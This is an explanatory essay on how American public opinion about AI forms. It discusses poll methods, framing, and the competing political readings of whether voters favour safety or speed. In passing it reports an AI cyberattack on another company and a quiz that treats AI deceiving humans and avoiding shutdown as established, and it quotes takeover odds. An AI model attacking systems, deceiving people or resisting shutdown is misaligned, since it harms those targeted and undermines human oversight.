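# Public opinion on AI: how it forms and whether it favors safety or speed

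## How AI polls work and how people form views of a new technology

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is what ordinary people think about AI systems and how governments should treat the companies that build them. Researchers measure it mainly with surveys. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies, none later than 2023, and warned that results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they sample and when they ask.

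Public opinion on AI matters now because people use AI widely and governments are deciding how tightly to regulate it. By June 2026, some White House officials were considering a formal safety review of the most advanced models, according to the background text in *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation. Congress had a bill to require safety tests before release and another to protect AI company employees who report dangers. Politicians who want to know whether voters prefer caution or fast development will look at polls like this one.

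Much of the argument concerns oversight, which here means legal requirements on AI developers, such as safety testing or incident reporting, with someone other than the developer checking compliance. A company's promise to test its own models does not count as oversight. Most proposals would apply only to frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time.

### Who answers

Pollsters draw a probability sample at random from the population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Some still do this by calling random telephone numbers, but more often they build a panel. As described in Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, the organization picks home addresses or phone numbers at random, recruits the people it finds there, and surveys them online, with a few interviews by telephone. An opt-in panel instead consists of people who signed up themselves,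 often through an online advertisement and for a small reward. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, used the firm's own opt-in panel, according to its methods note.

Max Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys of American attitudes to AI, all with probability samples and published question wording. Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, left out opt-in polls. To show what can go wrong with them, Roser cited one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth." According to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), The Economist and YouGov conducted that poll in December 2023.

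Pew Research Center (2024) repeated five questions from that poll, word for word, with 5,140 adults from its own randomly recruited panel. In Pew's sample, 3% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, the same share as in every other age group. Results on abortion also differed, with 48% of the young opt-in respondents opposing it in all or nearly all circumstances, against 23% in Pew's sample. Pew's researchers blame "bogus respondents," who rush through surveys for the reward and may claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions. In an earlier Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 and 24% of those who identified as Hispanic said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero.

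Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. Suppose one respondent in ten is careless and ticks "agree" every time. A view held by 3% of the public will then appear to have about 13% support, and one held by 70% will appear to have 73%. So an opt-in poll that finds a large majority for some AI policy is probably right that there is a majority, but its exact figure and its results for young people are much less reliable. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reached the conclusion in its title through a broader test, which gave one questionnaire to six online samples totaling 29,937 adults.

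### Weighting and the margin of error

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters included 55 Hispanic and 185 Black respondents (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026), but each group makes up 11% of the weighted results. On average, a Hispanic respondent therefore counts as about two people and a Black respondent as about 0.6. The Institute also weighted by gender, education, age, 2024 vote and whether respondents passed attention checks, which are questions that catch people who are not reading.

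Weighting makes the sample more representative and the estimate less precise. The usual measure of precision is the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the standard reading: with a margin of 3 points, 95 of 100 repetitions of the same survey should land within 3 points of the true value. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an opinion that about half of them hold, the margin is

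1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*), or roughly 0.98 / √*n*.

A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points at 95% confidence (0.98 / √1,007). The Institute reports 4.2 points, so after weighting, its poll is about as precise as a random sample of 545 people, or (0.98 / 0.042)². Statisticians call the ratio of the two sample sizes, here about 1.85, the design effect.

FLI's *AI Principles* (2026), a poll from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had almost the same number of respondents and a margin of error of 4.7 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, publishes its design effect. By contrast, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which an advocacy group sponsored, reports exactly the margin the formula gives for a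 simple random sample of 2,000, with no allowance for weighting.

| Poll | Respondents | Stated margin (points) | Margin for a random sample of that size | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 4.2 | 3.1 | about 545 |
| FLI, February 2026 | 1,004 | 4.7 | 3.1 | about 435 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | 3.48 | 2.7 | about 790 |
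| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 | 2.19 | 2.19 | unknown |

The margin of error grows quickly as a sample is divided into subgroups. The June poll included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. If weighting reduces precision as much for each party as for the whole sample, the margin is about 7 points for each party's figure and about 10 points for the gap between them. A five-point gap between the parties in a single poll of this size is therefore weak evidence that they differ.

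The margin of error also covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling. It leaves out errors from bad wording, dishonest answers and people the pollster never reaches. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called it a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), partly because readers take it for the total error. The formula further assumes a random sample, which opt-in polls don't use.

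### How the question is put

The simplest format gives people a statement and asks whether they agree. Its weakness is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. Hill and Roberts measured this in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* by writing each statement in two opposite versions and randomly assigning people to one. For example, some people saw the claim that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others saw the claim that he did not. Without acquiescence, the two versions would imply the same level of belief. Across six surveys in the United States and China, they usually implied different levels, and in the worst cases the original wording overstated a belief by 40 or 50 percentage points.

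Averaging the results of the two versions removes the bias if acquiescence is equally strong in both directions. If *t* is the true share and *b* is the bias, the first version yields *t* + *b* and the reversed one yields *t* − *b*, so their average is *t*. Hill and Roberts suspect that people fall back on "agree" most when a subject is new to them, which is a reason to be careful with polls about AI. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to agree or disagree with three statements about control, including one that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Agreeing was the cautious answer to all three, so nobody can tell from these items how much of the agreement is acquiescence.

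A forced choice, which makes the respondent pick between two stated positions, avoids the problem, and Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends it over agree/disagree questions. Its weakness is that the pollster chooses both positions. One of the June questions asked respondents to choose between voluntary and required government testing of AI models, which is a real policy dispute. Another asked them to choose between no regulation of AI and rules that would, among other things, keep AI from helping to build bioweapons. Few people in politics hold the first position, and the second is hard to reject.

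Answers also depend on whether a question mentions a policy's possible harms. In January 2003, Pew found 68% in favor of military action in Iraq, but 43% when the question added that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Many AI pollsters try to deal with this by giving respondents an argument from supporters and one from critics before asking the question.

A poll will report firmer opinion than exists if it has no answer for people without a view. In one Pew question that Roser compares with others, 37% took the middle answer between concern and excitement about AI, and without it they would have had to lean one way. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast on careers and global problems, that Pew often offers "Not sure" because AI is not at the front of most people's minds. When Pew asked whether AI would harm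 or benefit them personally, a third chose "Not sure", and Yam compared them to undecided voters.

Earlier questions in a poll can affect answers to later ones. In December 2008, 88% of Americans told Pew they were dissatisfied with the state of the country when the previous question was about George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% when it wasn't. The June poll by the AI Policy Institute asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI after thirteen other questions on the subject, several of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. That order probably pushed answers toward concern, though only an experiment that varied the order could show by how much.

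Whoever pays for a poll controls all these choices. Demand Progress asked a yes-or-no question about whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. The question doesn't mention cost or delay, and in the published results it follows one about AI and weapons of mass destruction. In a press release, *New Polling* (2026), the AI Policy Institute wrote that voters "want lawmakers to act." A company that wanted evidence for light regulation could just as easily tilt a questionnaire the other way. Sponsorship doesn't make the numbers false, but it is a good reason to read the exact wording before the percentage and to give more weight to a result that sponsors with opposite interests both find.

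### Where the answers come from

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that on most issues, most people don't have an opinion already formed for a pollster to record. It cites evidence that when interviewers asked the same people the same political question twice in 1980, six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Small changes in a questionnaire also had large effects. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters work in the United States, but 73% said so if interviewers had first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

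Their explanation rests on considerations, their term for reasons to favor one side of an issue. Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. When a pollster asks a question, people average the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of something they have thought about recently, including whatever the last question mentioned.

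Suppose a woman has ten considerations about AI in her head, six for caution and four for speed. If she rarely thinks about the subject, perhaps only one occurs to her when she is polled, and she will favor speed four times in ten. If she thinks about it more and five occur to her, she will favor speed only about one time in four, though her beliefs are the same. The less thought people have given a subject, the more their answers vary from one asking to the next, and the more easily a questionnaire can sway them.

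Zaller and Feldman tested the model in 1987 by interviewing 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June about jobs, public services and aid to Black Americans. Half the sample had to say what the issue brought to mind before answering, and roughly three quarters of them voiced some conflict. In May, one teacher wanted much more public spending because of a crisis in education, but in June wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. People's remarks also matched their answers fairly well, though Zaller and Feldman concede that this does not prove the thoughts produced the answers. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), an earlier paper on the same data, leaned toward the idea that a single dominant consideration usually decides the answer, while the later model allows for one or many.

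Older theories give other reasons why people's answers change. Philip Converse thought that many people have no real attitude and pick an answer almost at random, while Christopher Achen thought that people have stable attitudes that vague questions measure badly. If Achen is right, averaging enough AI polls will recover what the public really thinks. If Zaller and Feldman are right that people answer from whatever considerations are on their minds, an average of polls that all raise the same considerations will tilt the same way they do.

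Framing an issue means presenting it so that one consideration, such as cost, jobs or danger, stands out. Researchers measure the resulting change in stated opinion, called a framing effect, by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups. *Framing Theory* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) cites earlier work in which 85% of people would allow a hate group to hold a rally when the question began with the importance of free speech, and 45% when it began with the risk of violence.

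People seldom hear only one side of a real dispute, however. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, also from 2007, Chong and Druckman showed students and other adults arguments about urban growth and about an extremist group's rally, sometimes from one side and sometimes from both. They had tested beforehand which arguments people found strong. A strong argument alone moved opinion. Two strong arguments on opposite sides largely canceled out, and a strong one beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often. So a poll that gives only the case for regulation probably overstates the support that would remain after a public debate. A poll that gives both cases provides a closer estimate if the two are equally strong.

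Many people take their position on an issue from a politician or party they trust instead of studying the issue themselves. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, written two decades after his book on mass opinion, Zaller (2012) still thought that these cues from leaders explain much of what people tell pollsters, but he had become less sure that they explain how people behave. His doubt came from the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that presidents and candidates can get their supporters to adopt a position on a major issue, but the supporters give that position little weight when they vote.

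Salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, needs to be considered separately from their poll answers. Someone can support AI oversight in every poll without ever basing a vote on it. Zaller, following Converse, notes that small groups often care intensely about one narrow issue while most people ignore it, and such groups can have more political influence than a majority that cares less. He says he lacks strong evidence for his revised account as a whole.

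Polls can also miss strong public feeling. In 1963, John F. Kennedy believed that voters would vote him out if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time didn't show such a deep commitment, but Kennedy acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right.

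## Three views of what the polls mean for policy

In polls, Americans are regularly more worried than excited about AI, and a majority favors some kind of regulation. People who accept these results disagree about how governments should respond. Advocates of regulation think the public has chosen safety and lawmakers have yet to catch up. President Donald Trump and his allies want the country to build AI fast and regard the public's fear as exaggerated or as the work of campaigners. Several academic researchers think the worry is real but shallow, so the percentages are a weaker guide for politicians than they seem. These researchers aren't campaigning for either side, and some of their findings support a stronger government response.

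### The public has already chosen safety

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters don't want to stop AI but do want binding rules for it. It relies more on consistent answers in the think tank's June 2026 poll than on any single percentage. The poll asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and the cautious side won every time, with between 59% and 78%. When voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, they preferred the standards by three to one.

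Its best evidence for that conclusion concerns data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. 57% would ban a local data center when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would when the alternative came with safeguards. The wording of the ban was the same both times, so the difference comes from what people thought they would get instead.

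However, the eight questions came from one sponsor, so they are not independent tests, and one of them set regulation against an option that few people in politics defend. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center doesn't campaign on the issue, and its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) also reports majority support for more regulation, with 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, saying the government has done too little to regulate AI. Even among people who expect AI to be very good for the country, 43% agree.

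Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, believes the public is waiting to see what politicians will do. He sees "real potential rewards to either party" if it can convince voters that its approach is the right one. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that former President Barack Obama gave Democrats similar advice in September 2026, when he wanted them to campaign on AI with plans for safety, protecting children and lost jobs. According to the same article, lawmakers agree that more guardrails are needed, but even narrow attempts at rules have collapsed.

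Advocates blame lawmakers for that gap. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from a consumer advocacy group, says any lawmaker who sides with AI companies is "on the wrong side of public opinion." It also claims that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment. That claim goes well beyond the AI Policy Institute's results, in which most voters rejected a ban even on more powerful systems. People who want AI stopped and people who want it tested may back the same bill, but a poll showing support for testing isn't evidence that voters want AI stopped.

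Some conservatives share this view of the public. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* showed voters statements about AI without saying who had made them. Voters agreed most with a statement from Pope Leo XIV, followed by one from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. They agreed less with statements from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two prominent technology investors. Hiding the names helped by keeping people from simply following a leader they trust. But the think tank picked the quotations, and voters might have agreed more with a different one from Altman.

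Advocates also have to answer the charge that the public is ignorant. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The firm also scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. High scorers were keener than others on using AI to cure diseases, but also more worried about its risks and more in favor of strict regulation. If that holds up, a better-informed public would be more cautious.

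I expect the scoring explains part of this result. It marks people as correct if they believe AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people alarmed about AI, for good reasons or bad, will tend to score higher. Other measures of familiarity point the other way. Daily AI users and technology workers were more open than the average respondent to unrestricted development, although they also supported regulation.

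On competition with China, the pollster Tom Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that majorities of voters want the United States to keep its lead in AI and also want strict rules at home, but that most choose the rules when they can't have both.

### Build fast and discount the polls

When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and argued that winning would itself help with the risks. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, makes a fuller case for speed. In his op-ed *Will AI's future be American?*, he describes a Chinese plan to embed AI in 90% of the country's economy by 2030 and warns that the Communist Party would use AI to tighten its control over people's lives. He thinks AI will carry the values of whichever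 country leads.

The argument also depends on a premise that Cruz states in the Senate Commerce Committee's *‘We Must Do Both’*: "AI is coming whether you like it or not." If that is true, an American slowdown makes nobody safer and only changes who develops AI first. Cruz has applied this reasoning even to an AI takeover. When Elon Musk put the chance of one within ten years at 10% to 20%, Cruz replied that he would prefer American killer robots to Chinese ones, according to the Tribune News Service.

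David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now helps lead a White House advisory council, estimates that the US leads China in AI by six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). How much of that lead a rule would use up depends on its design. Suppose a safety review delays each American model by two months and Chinese developers face no delay. If a company can work on its next model during the review, it loses two months once, or roughly a quarter to a third of the lead. If work on each model has to wait for the review of the last one, the delays add up, and the lead disappears after three to five models. The China argument is therefore much stronger against rules that halt development than against rules that delay a release.

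This side worries about state laws almost as much as it does about China. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) quotes Sacks's fear that 1,200 different state AI laws could cost the country the race. A company that sells the same model everywhere would have to satisfy all of them. Sacks and Cruz favor preemption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that weakened state rules. Cruz has also proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would give developers relief from federal regulations that hinder them in testing new products. Preemption has little public support, with 16% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's poll saying they would bar states from regulating AI.

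Supporters of speed also argue that people would lose out by waiting. Trump has told communities that oppose data centers that they will end up "backwards and poor," and warned, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame" (Herrington 2026). In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, argues on medical grounds that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths.

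The speed camp's argument here starts with medical research, the only one of seven areas in which a majority of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's respondents expected AI to do good. The camp also has a reason to distrust polls, which is that public opinion will lean too far toward caution. Everyone can see the harm from a bad product, but someone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured two years earlier doesn't know it, and nobody blames the regulator. Andreessen thinks this has already happened with civilian nuclear power. He says its opponents invented the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe, and that holding nuclear power back was perhaps the worst mistake the West has made in his lifetime. But the same reasoning applies to safety testing, since nobody sees a disaster that testing prevents.

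Sacks argues that the polls reflect distrust manufactured by a "Doomer Industrial Complex," as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relies on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt and traces more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. He also points out that 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

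The donors did spend money, but the evidence that it changed public opinion is weak. The gap in optimism between China and the United States could have many causes, and Sacks himself has said that optimism is lower across Western countries, which an American publicity campaign wouldn't explain. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly fear cheating, bias and job loss, while the donors talk about human extinction. If the donors had shaped opinion, the public would probably repeat their worries.

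By June 2026 Sacks was also blaming the AI companies. He wrote that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to back away from their predictions of mass unemployment, but that "the damage to public trust is done" (Fortune, 2026). This explanation seems better to me, since many more people hear from Altman than from a nonprofit. It also makes the distrust harder to dismiss, because people who believe a company's own chief executive are not the victims of a plot.

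Cruz prefers to judge public opinion by election results. In Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he calls AI a "sleeper issue" in the 2024 election and presents the Republican victory as support for beating China and avoiding European-style regulation. Elections are a more serious test than polls, but voters had many other reasons to choose Trump, and it would be hard to show that AI was among the main ones.

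Industry leaders are divided on this view. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. His reasons, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), were that AI is getting better at building its own successors and that OpenAI models had carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. Altman agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Musk also backed Amodei. So did leaders at Google, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, sided with Trump and called the alarm excessive.

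Sacks responded with a charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down by themselves if they wanted to. He wrote that they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and stop asking for an approval process. In October he said that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the bill defines frontier AI as any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, and startups are much less able than Anthropic to afford lawyers and audits.

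Trump's own reply doesn't fit well with this. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks thinks the rules would protect the big companies and Trump thinks the rules would ruin them, so at most one of the two men can be right about the same rules.

Sacks would still leave AI companies subject to product liability, which lets people sue a manufacturer after its product harms them. An approval process would require permission before release. Liability isn't oversight in the sense used here, because nobody outside the company checks a system before it does damage. It also deters a company only up to the amount it could pay. That may be enough for ordinary accidents, but it is less convincing for the case that worries Amodei, a swarm of AI agents that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

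### The concern is wide but shallow

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They asked respondents to choose among three explanations of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. Among those who saw no political message during the survey, 24% correctly chose prediction, less than the one-third expected from random guessing. The others thought chatbots follow predefined rules or copy the way the human brain works. Yet 64% of the same group wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

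The survey then tested whether people would act. Nearly 43% of all respondents said they would sign a Change.org petition, but only about 3% did. Inconvenience probably explains part of the gap, since the polling company allowed the link only at the very end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same signing rate across the United States would still mean 6.8 million signatures. Of the people who signed, 52% chose a petition that called for both promoting the technology and protecting workers, 36% chose a pessimistic one and 12% an optimistic one.

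In the study's experiment, political messages about AI failed to make people more willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties avoid the subject. Populist parties do well on issues where the public holds extreme positions, but most people's positions on AI are moderate. Mainstream parties can't easily use their standard policies, because warnings about AI don't make voters much more supportive of redistribution. Nobody knows yet who will gain or lose from AI, so parties can't tell which voters to court.

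Ignoring the polls could still be risky for politicians. Battiston and colleagues describe an unmet demand for policy and worry that it could put people off politics altogether. In a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, Dreksler and colleagues want public opinion to inform policy, but they warn that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The vast majority of the survey questions in their database ask only what people think. They also found low to middling trust in technology companies and often not much more in governments. Someone who wants AI regulated but doubts that the government would do it well may not push hard for a law.

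The Future of Life Institute, which is on the other side of the argument, provides some of the evidence that public opinion is shallow. In its own survey, it describes Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep."

The main weakness of this view is that its evidence is old. The review's database stops in 2023 and the petition experiment took place in 2024, before AI became a major election-year issue. Superville and Tang report that by September 2026, Americans from both parties were complaining about the farmland, water and electricity that data centers use, and many communities were trying to block them. These people are acting on their opinions, but they are opposing buildings near their homes, and it isn't clear that they would do as much for a law on testing frontier models.

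### Where the three views part

The most direct test of these views is to ask people about safety in questions that mention trade-offs such as slower growth, later cures or a Chinese lead. If the public has really chosen safety, people should still choose it. The speed camp expects support to fall once people see what they would give up. Researchers who think opinion is shallow expect the answer to depend on how the pollster describes the trade-off, and they would add that respondents don't give anything up by answering a survey.

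The size of framing effects matters to all three views. Sacks's claim that donors manufactured distrust can be right only if messages strongly affect opinion. The AI Policy Institute's case rests on getting the same majority from every wording, so it requires framing effects to be fairly weak. Large effects would also support the view that opinion is shallow, particularly if they faded within weeks.

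There is also a dispute about which reasons for oversight persuade people. The groups that campaign for it talk mostly about weapons and loss of control, while the most visible public anger is about electricity and land. A majority that supports oversight for different reasons can look solid in a poll and then split over a particular bill. It could also be stronger than a majority with one reason, if each group finds something in the bill to like.

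The reward that Levendusky describes for either party exists only while neither party owns the issue. Trump has now called the danger a "HOAX," and many Republicans take their cues from him. If their poll answers move toward his view, the majority that advocates describe will shrink and look more like one party's position. If their answers don't change, that would be good evidence that people hold the opinion for their own reasons.

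Andreessen's complaint about nuclear power assumes that public fear can stop an industry, which counts against the view that concern about technology seldom has consequences. The example is also a problem for advocates of regulation. They say they want safe development, but according to their critics, demands for safety led to very little nuclear development at all.

Congress has so far done little to turn majority opinion on AI into law, and each of the three views can explain why. Advocates think lawmakers haven't caught up with their voters, the speed camp thinks they are showing sensible restraint, and the researchers think this is what usually happens when most people want something but few base their vote on it. Only the advocates' explanation implies that lawmakers should lose votes for inaction.

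## What shapes people's views of AI

Sacks thinks campaigners taught Americans to distrust AI, while advocates of regulation think people have noticed real dangers. One way to test these explanations is to look at when the worry grew and among whom, because a cause that came after the worry grew, or that didn't reach the people who became worried, can't be the main one.

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the results as percentages:

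| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Both equally | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The middle group shrank by ten points and the excited group by five. The changes since 2023 have been small and may be chance. The June 2026 survey reached 3,488 adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel, according to the survey firm SSRS, and even a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of 1.7 points.

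The national total has stayed flat, but young adults' views have changed. In June 2026, for the first time, more than half of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that their excitement has also fallen. If young adults have grown more worried since 2023 and the national figure has not moved, older Americans as a group can't have grown more worried.

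Bentley University and Gallup ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the "more harm" share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share began rising earlier, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

Quinnipiac University, which calls random telephone numbers, asks about AI's harm and good in people's day-to-day lives and offers no "equal" answer. Its *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the "more harm" share rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. These levels aren't comparable with Gallup's because the questions differ. But both pollsters, using different methods, found a clear rise from 2025 to 2026, so the rise is hard to dismiss as an accident of wording.

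Two changes need explaining, a jump in concern about AI in 2023 and a turn toward more negative views between 2025 and early 2026 that was strongest among young people.

### Use and familiarity

Americans did not come to trust AI's information more as more of them used AI in the year to March 2026, although people often fear a new technology less once they have used it. Quinnipiac found that the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%, but the share who trust AI's information most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21%.

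The flat trust figure is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that familiarity builds trust. The share who said they had never used AI fell only from 33% to 27%. Even if trying AI made a person 20 points more likely to trust it, six new users in every hundred people would raise the national figure by about one point, which a poll of this size can't detect. Heavier use by existing users might raise it further. The 11-point rise in expected harm is a bigger problem for the theory. It happened while use was growing quickly, so something else must have outweighed any reassurance from familiarity.

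*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people who used AI more tended to trust it more and feel better about it. The finding comes from a 2026 Gallup survey of about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries, conducted for Microsoft, which sells AI products. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that "we do not know which direction that relationship runs." People who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. In the United States, 68% of daily users were still worried, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026).

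Selection could also hide a real effect of experience. Early adopters of a technology are mostly enthusiasts, while later ones may start using it because an employer or school expects it. As they join, the average user becomes warier even if nobody has changed their mind.

Quinnipiac's March poll also asked people how much they know about AI. The table shows how their other answers varied with that, in percent:

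| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat excited | Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50 | 44 | 25 |
| A good amount | 39 | 44 | 26 |
| Just some | 35 | 37 | 19 |
| Hardly anything | 31 | 12 | 12 |

People who say they know a lot about AI are more excited, more trusting and more worried than people who say they know almost nothing. Only about 200 respondents claimed a great deal of knowledge, so the margin of error for that row is about 9 points, but the 19-point gap in strong concern between the top and bottom rows is larger than chance would usually produce. Familiarity seems to strengthen both positive and negative feelings about AI. However, respondents rated their own knowledge, and some may have read a great deal about AI because it already alarmed them.

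Countries that use AI more don't necessarily trust it more, either. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark and Romania, which have the highest and lowest use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in the European Union. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes had used it in the previous three months, compared with 17.8% of Romanians. Yet Romanians rated their trust in AI at 4.1 on a seven-point scale and Danes at 3.8. The trust figures come from online panels, and the Romanian panel probably overstates trust among Romanians as a whole. In that panel, 56% had a university degree, and members reported slightly more regular AI use than the Danish panel, the reverse of the national pattern.

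The trust data come from a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which also estimated what predicts trust across all the countries studied. Confidence in the organizations that build AI and in the rules around it had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.11 for knowledge and training. Part of that difference may come from overlap between this confidence and trust in AI, since people who trust AI will tend to say that those in charge of it are doing well. But the result fits Gallup's findings on young Americans. The share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

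### Values

Opinions about new technologies often follow from general beliefs about society. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021 and measured four such beliefs with four questions each. Individualists think people should look after themselves without interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups defined by race, gender or wealth. Risk-averse people avoid risks in everyday life, and techno-skeptics distrust new technology and the motives of those who make it. The researchers then asked respondents whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

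Techno-skeptics were less supportive of using AI. Individualists were more supportive, and so were egalitarians and risk-averse people, although the latter two groups are usually skeptical of new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would weaken existing hierarchies. They add that this hope conflicts with AI developers' growing knowledge of bias in such systems.

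Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is another possible reason. The survey used agree-disagree scales, so a respondent with this tendency would look egalitarian, individualist, cautious and pro-AI at once. Acquiescence can't fully explain the result, because it would also make techno-skeptics look keen on AI, and they didn't.

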